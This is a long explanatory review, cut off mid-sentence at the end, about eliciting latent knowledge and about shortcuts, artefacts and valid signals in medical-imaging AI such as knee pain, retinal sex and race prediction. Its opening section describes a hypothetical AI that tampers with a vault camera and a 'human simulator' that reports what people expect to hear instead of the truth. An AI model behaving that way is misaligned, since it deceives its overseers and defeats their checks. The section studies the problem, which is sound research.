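Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use a thought experiment to show why training on human answers could hide what a model has learned. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts the security camera's video after each possible series of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appeared safe after a thief had taken it. To predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out that the camera would show a false picture. The problem is how to get the system to report this.

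An obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in situations simple enough for people to be confident. Two ways of answering would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the system's own information about the vault into an answer. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would say after watching the video. They give the same answers wherever people are right. But if the diamond is gone and the system has undetectably tampered with the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

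Suppose people label 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong. A model that answers every question correctly matches 990 of their labels, while a model that perfectly predicts what people will say matches all 1,000, so training favours the second model. If people make no mistakes, both models match every label and the labels favour neither. Similarly, if a model trained on radiologists' readings can detect tumours they miss, it scores better in training by calling those scans normal. Researchers have found that training models on human approval can raise approval without making the answers more correct.

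One reply is to install more cameras and have people check more carefully. Christiano and colleagues agree that this is sensible, but warn that it may fail once a system can carry out very complicated plans. They also think it is dangerous to rely on more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Another reply is that direct translation may be easier to learn, since the system already has the information it needs. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. The finding that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes gives this view some limited support. The support is limited because those teachers were small models, and a model trained on human writing has had far more practice at predicting people than the students had at predicting their teachers.

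The thought experiment also simplifies how AI systems work by assuming that both the system and the person reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues answer that a good training method should still work when a system reasons this simply, and that messier reasoning would probably make honest reporting harder to train. ARC, the research centre where they worked, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

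Researchers have also tried to read correct answers directly from a model's internal activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong, which shows that a model can contain a correct answer it does not give. But the researchers had created the errors and knew the true answers. Human errors may be harder to separate from the truth inside a model, especially when people do not know they are making them.

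One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found, which recovered 93% of the gap, uses a similar idea. Without using labels, it searches the student's activations for a pattern that behaves like the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The pattern alone doesn't determine which end means "right", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher more often. If the teacher were wrong on most cases, the method would pick the wrong end and reverse every answer.

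Researchers can distinguish a translator from a simulator by their answers only in cases where people are wrong and the true answer is available. EleutherAI likewise argues that when a student seems to have surpassed its teacher, someone still has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Dorner and colleagues proved that less accurate judges can reduce the number of true answers needed by at most half.

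## Valid signals, shortcuts and artefacts: the case of knee X-rays

A model can predict a trusted outcome better than experts do at one hospital and still fail at another. Whether it has found a valid signal depends on which features it uses and why they predict the outcome.

A *valid signal* is a feature that predicts the target because of a real link to it, and keeps predicting it where the model will be used. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the target only because of how researchers collected the data. An *artefact* is a by-product of the measuring process, which can mislead or inform depending on whether people understand its origin. An artefact can also be a shortcut. For example, if one clinic treats the sickest patients and its machine leaves a faint shadow on its scans, a model could use the shadow to predict the diagnosis.

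### Shortcuts pass the usual test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could succeed by using the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on the usual test set, a random part of the same data kept back from training, because the positions follow the same pattern there. When the researchers changed the positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

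The same thing happened with a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. It did well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to factor in how common pneumonia was there. According to Geirhos and colleagues, larger datasets do not remove the problem, because many shortcuts come from ordinary regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass.

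They define a shortcut by contrasting it with the solution people intended, which they accept is "in the eye of the beholder". This definition works for recognising cows because everyone knows what a cow looks like. It works less well for a model that may have found a sign of disease no doctor knows about, since nobody could have intended the model to use it. In that case, it is better to judge the feature by whether it keeps predicting the disease than by whether a doctor would have chosen it.

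A feature can predict a condition in every hospital and still be useless for diagnosing it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so the two probably go together everywhere, but a patient who still needs the diagnosis has no drain yet.

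### Artefacts can be informative

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that a strange pattern in a network's behaviour may be an artefact. Researchers often consider only whether such a pattern is signal or random noise. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about the position and brightness of a light source, but its appearance also depends on the lens. People who know this can use the flare to locate the sun, while others may mistake it for an object in the scene.

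Buckner also describes the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when engineers approximate a signal by adding waves together. Near a sudden jump, the sum overshoots. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, but not to the signal's value there.

A feature can therefore predict something accurately without being part of it. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through a particular forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The migraines produced a jagged arc in his vision, which was a perfect sign that he was in the forest but was not part of it.

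A feature that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people miss. Whether a feature counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. The traces an X-ray machine leaves in its images could mislead a study of pain but help an archivist identify the clinic that took an unlabelled image.

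Buckner concludes that researchers should neither trust such features blindly nor dismiss them. He recommends finding out which network designs produce which patterns, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether changing that pattern changes anything else. For example, medicine for his migraines would not have changed the forest.

### Training on labels that look wrong

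Buckner was responding to an experiment with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these alterations often change features that are useful for classifying images. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as a malfunction.

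Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature in image x, scaled so that its average is 0. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is *robustly useful* if this still holds after an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change, δ, to each image:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

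A feature that meets only the first condition predicts the label in ordinary images, but tiny changes can cancel or reverse it. To find out whether networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. They altered each photograph slightly until the network put it in a chosen new class, for example turning a "dog" into a "cat".
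3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people still saw a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
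| Altered, with the same new class for every member of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relies only on what people can see will call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% score in the last row means that the network also learned features that people could not see.

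A person checking those training labels would have rejected all of them, yet they contained enough information to train a fairly good classifier. But that information came from the original network, which had learned from correct labels, so the experiment doesn't justify trusting labels that are wrong for other reasons.

Other researchers have explained the result differently. In the geometric account of *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), the alterations push each image just across the original network's boundary between classes. A new network trained on the shifted images would draw its boundary in much the same place, so ordinary images would fall on the correct side of it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use real features of the data from those that don't, and predicts that the first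 group will keep their effect after random transformations.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a feature may help with one kind of training but be nearly useless for others. They made sets of images with only robust features or only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each set in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones.

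Adversarial images that fooled one network trained on labels usually fooled others trained on labels, even those with different designs, but seldom fooled networks trained in another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular kind of training. Their result also limits what researchers can learn by comparing methods, as Buckner recommends, because several networks trained on labels may all find the same pattern as a result of their shared training.

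Still, a pattern with a real link to the class could fail their test, because a network that learns to fill in missing parts of a picture could ignore the pattern if it is faint. Both groups also tested their networks on images from the same collections as the training images, so neither experiment can show whether the features would predict the class in photographs that someone else collected, which is what separates a valid signal from a shortcut.

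### Predicting pain from knee X-rays

Medical researchers faced this problem with public knee images and health records from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Radiologists graded each X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

These grades are a poor guide to pain. Some patients with severe damage feel little, and others with hardly any visible damage feel a lot. Black patients also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This difference may come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from physical damage that the grade misses. The grading system's developers worked decades ago with white British patients.

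Emma Pierson and colleagues investigated this in a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*. They trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, so that it could learn features the grades leave out. They also trained it to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to guide it towards medically relevant patterns. Its only input was the X-ray.

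The data covered 4,172 patients, with up to five visits each. Before the analysis, Pierson and colleagues randomly set aside 1,295 patients and tested the finished network on them. Its predictions explained 16% of the variance in their pain (a correlation of about 0.40), while the grade explained 10% (about 0.32).

To measure the racial gap, they fitted the equation

pain = constant + G × (patient is Black) + s × severity,

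where G is the difference in pain that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe. With no measure of severity in the equation, the gap was 10.6 points. Including the radiologists' grade reduced it to 9.7 points, or by 9%. Including the network's prediction instead reduced it to 6.1 points, or by 43%. The network also accounted for 32% of the gap between patients with lower and higher incomes, while the grade accounted for 16%.

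The network's predictions leave 84% of the variance in pain unexplained, so they are a poor guide to any one patient's pain. But if the network's advantage over the grade comes from the knee itself, the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade does not include.

Pierson and colleagues tested several other explanations. In some of these tests, they measured how much reported pain changed with each one-point change in predicted pain. The change was 0.94 points before any adjustment.

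| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's scale is simply finer than a five-level grade | Sort the predictions into five levels of the same sizes as the grades | They still explained 15% of the variance and matched the grade only 49% of the time |
| The network combines known features in a better way | Adjust for the grade and the 18 other features | 0.95 |
| The network recognises race, income or education | Adjust for all three | 0.83 |
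| The network recognises the clinic, the visit or patient characteristics such as age and weight | Adjust for these and several others | 0.77 |
| The network relies on features peculiar to one clinic | Train on four of the five clinical centres and test on the fifth, for each centre in turn | It explained 13% of the variance on average, against 10% for the grade |
| The network relies on marks outside the joint | Cover small areas of the X-ray and see how the prediction changes | The joint space and its surroundings mattered most |

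Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose network prediction was one standard deviation worse also had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

However, Pierson and colleagues could not say which features of the knee the network was using, and they wrote that it needed to be tested on independent groups of patients.

### Predicting beer and refried beans

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used networks to predict from X-rays in the same collection whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which should not be detectable in a knee X-ray. Dartmouth Health, the hospital group where the researchers worked, describes the accuracy as surprising in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. It says that such predictions have no medical basis and attributes this kind of success to features such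 as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site.

In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which clinical centre an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. They used ResNet-18, the design that Pierson and colleagues had used to predict pain. Patients' characteristics and outcomes differed considerably between centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict the outcome.

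For example, suppose two clinics each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 60% of patients at the first clinic avoid refried beans but only 20% at the second. A network that can identify only the clinic can predict "avoids" for every patient at the first and "eats" for every patient at the second. It will be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for always predicting "eats". But its predictions do not distinguish between patients at the same clinic who eat beans and those who avoid them.

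Hill and colleagues tried to remove such cues, with little success. They found that a network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that when they blocked one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. In Hill's view, the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine.

Some of the cues may have been biological. A knee X-ray probably contains information about a person's weight, and perhaps their age and sex, all of which could be correlated with what they eat and drink. If a network predicted beer drinking from weight rather than from any direct sign of it in the knee, the association might still well hold at other clinics. The bean and beer results are a strong reason for caution about using accuracy as evidence, but they do not show that every prediction from these X-rays depends on the equipment.

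### Which of the checks answer the objection

Differences between clinics could conceivably be large enough to produce Pierson's result. Pain scores in the collection had a standard deviation of 16.2 points. If the network's extra 6% of explained variance came only from recognising the clinic, the clinics' average scores would need a standard deviation of about 4 points (16.2 × √0.06).

Testing the network on a centre left out of its training addresses this well. Everyone in the test attends the same centre, so recognising it explains none of the differences between them. The network still explained more of the variance than the grade did at all five centres. It averaged 13%, close to the 14% that the same calculation gave for the original network, which was trained on all the centres.

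Testing a model on a held-out centre is a less convincing check for cues that several centres share, such as those from similar equipment. In *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026) do not regard a held-out centre from the Osteoarthritis Initiative as truly independent, because the centres follow the same protocols and quality control.

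The statistical adjustments cover many of the cues that worry Hill and colleagues, including the centre and patients' drinking habits. But researchers can adjust only for recorded characteristics that they thought to include. Pierson and colleagues adjusted for the visit, for instance, which is not quite the same as the date of the X-ray if patients joined the study at different times. The fall from 0.94 to 0.77 suggests that recorded characteristics account for some, but well under half, of the network's success.

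Covering parts of the image is a weaker check. It can expose a network that relies on a marker in the corner, but the X-ray machine's effect on contrast or texture may extend across the whole image, including the joint. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in chest X-rays and photographs of the eye, warns that a model may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

A network's ability to predict later pain also doesn't show that it uses valid signals rather than shortcuts. A patient's clinic, income and habits tend to stay the same, so a network that detected them could predict who would be in pain a year later.

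The reduction in the racial gap needs a separate argument, because the network could have produced it by recognising race, even if it also detected real damage. *SHORTKIT-ML* reports that researchers can recover patients' demographic characteristics from what radiology models have learned. Suppose Black patients' knees were no more damaged than other patients', but the network recognised race and predicted 4.5 points more pain for Black patients. Including its prediction in the equation would reduce the gap from 10.6 points to 6.1, the same reduction that Pierson and colleagues found. The prediction could still track pain within each group, so their adjustment for race does not rule out this explanation.

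Another of their experiments provides some evidence against this possibility. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it had no direct way to learn that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much on average. A good part of the reduction therefore comes from something other than recognising race. Pierson and colleagues attribute the benefit of diverse training data to better learning about the knees of underserved patients, but the data would also benefit a network that had learned to recognise race.

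A feature can also be a valid signal of pain without being a sign of damage. If people with sore knees stood slightly differently for an X-ray, a network could use their posture to predict pain at any clinic. Those predictions would not support the claim that the grade misses physical damage inside the joint.

Together, the checks make it unlikely that the pain network merely recognises clinics, but they don't show how much of its advantage comes from damage that radiologists overlook. It would help to test a bean or beer network on an unseen centre too. If it failed there while the pain network succeeded, the two results would look much less alike.

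### Evidence from other patients

The pain result does not appear to have been replicated in patients outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, also trained a network to predict pain, but their more than 50,000 X-rays came from the same collection, so a similar result could depend on the same shortcuts.

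An older study, *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), used a separate group of 2,756 people from the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study (MOST). It used software measurements of bone shape and texture to identify people with frequent knee pain. For pain reported at the clinic visit, the best automated method did no better than a full set of human grades. Its ROC AUC was 0.656, compared with 0.664 for all the human-graded features together and 0.648 for the Kellgren–Lawrence grade alone.

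This counts only slightly against Pierson's result. The software extracted measurements its designers had chosen, whereas Pierson's network could learn from any part of the image. Minciullo and colleagues also found that X-rays matched pain better when patients had given the same answer on three occasions. The ROC AUC for the human grades was then 0.739, compared with 0.628 to 0.667 for single reports. Day-to-day changes in pain may therefore account for some of the variance that Pierson's network did not explain.

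Related models have tended to do worse on new patients. Gillani and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that used neural networks to predict whether a knee would get worse. All but one trained their models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and only nine tested them on independent data. The median ROC AUC was 0.81 for tests within the original dataset and 0.75 for tests on independent data.

A similar drop could eliminate the pain network's small lead over the radiologists' grade, unless the grade also predicted pain less well in the new group. A fair test would compare the network and the grade on the same patients. MOST has the X-rays, grades and pain reports needed, although Gillani and colleagues caution that its research protocols and patients resemble those of the Osteoarthritis Initiative in some respects. X-rays from routine care would be a harder test.

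## Signals that models found in other medical images

The knee network still needs testing on patients from an independent study. Researchers have tested some other unexpected signals more widely. Models have identified patients' sex from retinal photographs and their self-reported race from X-rays. They have also given high scores to mammograms that radiologists cleared before a cancer appeared. When models misestimate a patient's age, the errors also seem to be related to the patient's health.

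### Sex from photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks identified sex with a ROC AUC of 0.97, both for 12,026 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and for 999 patients of EyePACS, a US eye-screening service.

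None of those patients were in the training data, but their photographs came from the same two organisations as the training photographs, so a network that relied on a shortcut could have passed both tests. Eye doctors suggested many possible cues, including, half-jokingly, traces of mascara.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that clinicians trained on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, using software that required no programming. They then tested it on patients of Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London. Many of these patients had disease in the fovea, the small central area of the retina responsible for sharp vision.

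| Test photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 1,287 | 86.5% |
| Moorfields, all | 252 | 78.6% |
| Moorfields, no disease in the fovea | 144 | 85.4% |
| Moorfields, disease in the fovea | 108 | 69.4% |

The new hospital and its different camera probably had little effect on the model's accuracy, which hardly fell for patients without disease in the fovea. The overall drop from 86.5% to 78.6% is therefore weak evidence that the model had relied on a shortcut. With 144 photographs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. The same company made both cameras, and Korot and colleagues could not rule out that a few patients appeared in both collections.

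One of the model's apparent errors in the UK Biobank test may have been correct. The participant's recorded sex differed from the result of a genetic test. The model's prediction matched the genetic test, but the researchers scored it against the record. This single case is weak evidence, since the model's predictions differed from the record for 13.5% of photographs.

Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, trained new networks to predict sex from photographs taken at 18 German study centres. The best reached 84% accuracy and a ROC AUC of 0.92. This shows that the information is present in a third large collection, though they did not test whether the older networks work on German patients. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched men and women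 with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. Their network could still predict sex, with a ROC AUC of 0.75, after training on only 2,071 photographs from this group.

Finding the responsible features has been harder. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, covered small squares of 120 photographs and recorded how their network's prediction changed. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, mattered in 80% of the photographs, and the centre of the macula, around the fovea, in about half. This method locates a cue without identifying it. The researchers then marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but their sizes and positions overlapped too much between men and women to distinguish the sexes. The angles between the blood vessels near the disc did differ.

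Dieck and colleagues also tested a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which is inactive in each cell, and this could leave a patchy pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

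Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used maps of this kind only as a source of ideas:

1. They trained a network and studied which parts of the photographs affected its answers.
2. They wrote down 14 differences that might exist between male and female retinas.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly.
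4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, and five held up.

In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Repeating the measurements on new photographs protects against differences that appear by chance when researchers test many features at once. However, this network had a ROC AUC of only 0.73, so these five features may not be the ones that Poplin's networks used to reach 0.97.

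*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that combines 42 measurements of colour, vessel angles and optic disc shape. It identifies sex with 80.4% accuracy in adults over 40. The paper contrasts this with 97% for AI, but Poplin's 0.97 is a ROC AUC, not an accuracy. If a network's scores for men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, a ROC AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. The same conversion gives 85% for Korot's model and 84% for the best German network, close to their actual accuracies. The gap between the formula and the networks is therefore smaller than it looks, although the formula's accuracy was measured on healthy eyes from one Japanese island.

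Some of the remaining information may concern depth. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network that reached 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina. Yamashita and colleagues suspect that sex hormones shape the retina, because their measurements distinguished boys from girls better at about age 11 than at age 8, but they have not tested this against hormone levels.

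Several groups have found the signal in different image collections, so it now counts as confirmed, but it is only partly explained. Researchers can name features that differ between the sexes but cannot show that these features account for the networks' full accuracy.

### Self-reported race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that they could not identify a patient's race from a scan and that race did not affect how they read one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' race from medical images. They treated race as a social category and used each patient's self-reported race as the correct label.

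Networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays with ROC AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection. When the researchers trained a network on one of three collections and tested it on another, the AUCs for identifying Black patients were between 0.96 and 0.98, so a quirk of one hospital is unlikely to explain the results. Networks also identified race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

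The researchers then looked for the cue. In some tests they tried to predict race from a suspected cue alone, and in others they removed the cue from the image:

| Suspected cue | Test | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Use only body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease | Use only the patient's diagnoses | Up to 0.61 |
| Breast tissue | Use only breast density and age | 0.61, against 0.81 with the mammogram |
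| Several characteristics together | Use age, sex, disease and body build | Up to 0.65 |
| Dense bone | Remove the brightest detail from chest X-rays | About 0.95 |
| One area of the chest | Use only a ninth of the X-ray | Usually almost the same as with the whole image |

Changing the image quality did not isolate the cue either. The networks did better than chance on X-rays reduced to a grid of 4 by 4 pixels. They also did well after a filter removed broad shapes and left only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Blurring the images lowered the ROC AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but no single filter or region accounted for the signal.

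Many weak cues could produce this pattern. If the cues were independent and their values followed bell curves, about 45 of them, each with a ROC AUC of 0.61 like the patient's diagnoses, would together give 0.97. A network that combined so many cues would lose little accuracy when researchers blocked any one. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features might be partly responsible, but they could not identify one that explained the result.

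The researchers thought differences in how hospitals take X-rays were an unlikely cause. In two of their collections, staff had imaged all patients in the same locations and with the same processes, presumably regardless of race. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still worked.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) used two popular chest X-ray datasets to show that technical choices in taking and processing the images influence what a network predicts about race. Part of the effect reflects biases in the original datasets. For example, if staff more often X-ray one group of patients in bed with a portable machine, the network could use the look of a portable X-ray as a clue to race, even within one hospital. Other researchers have predicted race using only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. This count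 discards the anatomy but may still reflect the patient's build and the machine's exposure.

Lotter then adjusted a diagnostic model to compensate for the technical differences, without giving it data on patients' race. This reduced the gap between patient groups in how often the model missed disease. The result supports the view that image settings contribute to unequal diagnoses, although they only partly explain how models can predict race.

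The cue may also differ between types of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* studied heart MRI scans of Black and White participants in UK Biobank. Networks that predicted race relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart. In chest X-rays, by contrast, most small areas were enough to predict race.

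Researchers have confirmed that models can predict self-reported race from medical images. Image settings are an established part of the explanation, but the rest remains open. A network diagnosing disease could use race as a shortcut, just as the knee network might have used it to predict pain. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model encoded far more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. The model also missed disease more often in Black patients, women and younger people than in others, and these gaps were larger than the radiologists'. Together, these findings suggest that the model may have used race to make its diagnoses, but they do not prove it.

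### Cancers in mammograms that radiologists had cleared

As with the pancreatic cancers that REDMOD flagged, later diagnoses let researchers revisit a model's apparent false alarms on mammograms that radiologists had cleared.

In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) studied 429 Swedish women with *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. A commercial AI system scored each woman's last screening mammogram from 1 to 10 and gave 143 of the mammograms the highest score. The system is designed to give that score to about a tenth of all mammograms, so about 43 would have received it if the scores were unrelated to cancer.

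Two experienced radiologists then looked at the mammograms again, knowing that cancer had followed. They found at least a minimal sign of it in 96 of the 143, and in 83 of those the system had also marked the correct place. These 83, or 19% of all the interval cancers, are the best candidates for early detection, because a high score without a correct location might reflect only a type of breast tissue that makes cancer more likely.

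This study could not show how often the system raises false alarms, because every woman in it had cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122,969 Mammography Examinations* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) used data from the ordinary Norwegian screening programme. Of 205 interval cancers, 92 followed a mammogram with the highest score. If a tenth of all mammograms received that score, about 11,600 high-scoring mammograms did not lead to a cancer diagnosis at screening. An interval cancer then followed about 8 in every 1,000 of these, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 mammograms overall. The score carried information that the radiologists had not acted on, but more than 99% of these high scores did not precede an interval cancer.

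Some of the remaining women may have had cancers that were found only at their next screening. Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues (2020) counted these too in *Effect of artificial intelligence-based triaging of breast cancer screening mammograms*. They considered offering further tests to the 5% of women with the highest AI scores among those whom radiologists had cleared. That group would have included 53 of 200 women with later interval cancers and 121 of 347 whose cancers radiologists found at the next screening. The tests could have found at most this many cancers, because some of the tumours may have been too small to detect at the time or may not yet have existed.

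A retrospective study also cannot show what radiologists would do with the scores. They might dismiss a correct warning, or recall many healthy women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. For the other half, an AI system scored the mammograms first. One radiologist then read most of them and two read those with the highest scores, with the system's marks to help them. The trial therefore tested radiologists with AI, not AI alone.

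| | Found at screening | Found between screenings | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with AI | 338 | 82 | 338/420 = 80.5% |
| Radiologists without AI | 262 | 93 | 262/355 = 73.8% |

The AI-supported group had no more false alarms. It also had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93), but this difference was not statistically significant. With two groups of almost equal size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13 cancers, and the actual difference was 11.

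Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the later count was only 11 lower. Some of the rest would probably have appeared at the next screening or later. Others might never have harmed the woman, the problem of overdiagnosis that Adamson and Welch raised about melanoma. Detecting either kind raises the share of cancers found at screening, so the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% does not show how many women benefited.

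Later diagnoses have confirmed that some of the model's apparent false alarms were early detections. In many cases radiologists can point to a sign of cancer once they know where to look, so the model had used a visible feature that they had missed or judged harmless. Nobody has shown what causes the high scores on mammograms that still look normal in hindsight.

### Age from images of the brain and retina

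Doctors can see that a brain has shrunk or that blood vessels in the eye have narrowed with age, but they cannot tell a person's age from such an image to within a few years. Poplin's network estimated age from retinal photographs in UK Biobank with an average error of 3.26 years. The best German network had an average error of 2.96 years.

Many researchers treat the difference between a model's age estimate and a person's actual age as a measurement. By the usual standard, any difference is the model's mistake, because a birth certificate establishes the true age. If a model estimates 67 for a woman of 62, these researchers say she has an *age gap* of +5 years, and they ask whether people with larger gaps are less healthy.

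People whose brains or retinas look older to a model than they are have, on average, a higher risk of death. In *Brain age predicts mortality*, Cole, Ritchie and colleagues (2018) trained a model on brain scans of healthy people and applied it to 669 Scots aged about 73. Those with older-looking brains walked more slowly, had weaker grips and did worse on tests of reasoning. Each extra year of apparent age went with a risk of death about 6% higher over the following years. In *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker for mortality risk*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2023) followed about 36,000 UK Biobank participants for a median of 11 years. Each year by which the age estimated from the retina exceeded actual age went with a 2% higher risk of death. At that rate, a gap of five years would mean a risk about 10% higher, which is of little use for advising one patient.

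*Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* likewise linked the retinal gap to deaths, dementia, cancer and heart disease. The gap was more strongly linked to metabolic syndrome (a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar) in men, and to the blood vessels of the retina in women. A five-year gap may therefore mean different things in men and women.

The gap also contains ordinary statistical error. Models tend to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people, because keeping uncertain estimates near the average reduces error. In UK Biobank, Poplin's network explained 74% of the variance in age. If its estimates are well calibrated, a person 10 years older than average will get an estimate only 7.4 years above average, which is a gap of −2.6 years even if their health is typical for their age. Researchers have to adjust for age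 before they compare people's gaps, or they may mistake this pattern for an effect of ageing.

Poor photographs are another possible source. In the German study, between 80% and 90% of photographs were usable in people under 40, compared with 41% in the oldest group. A model could learn to treat a cloudy image as a sign of age. Someone with an early cataract would then appear to have an old retina, even though the cloudiness was in the lens at the front of the eye.

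A more basic objection is that a better model of age can make the gap less informative. A perfect model would estimate everyone's age exactly, so every gap would be zero and none could say anything about health. The problem begins well before that point. Suppose a scan has two features that change with age. The first also depends on health, which moves it up or down by a typical 3 years. The second varies only for reasons unrelated to health. A model that minimises its error gives more weight to whichever feature follows age more closely:

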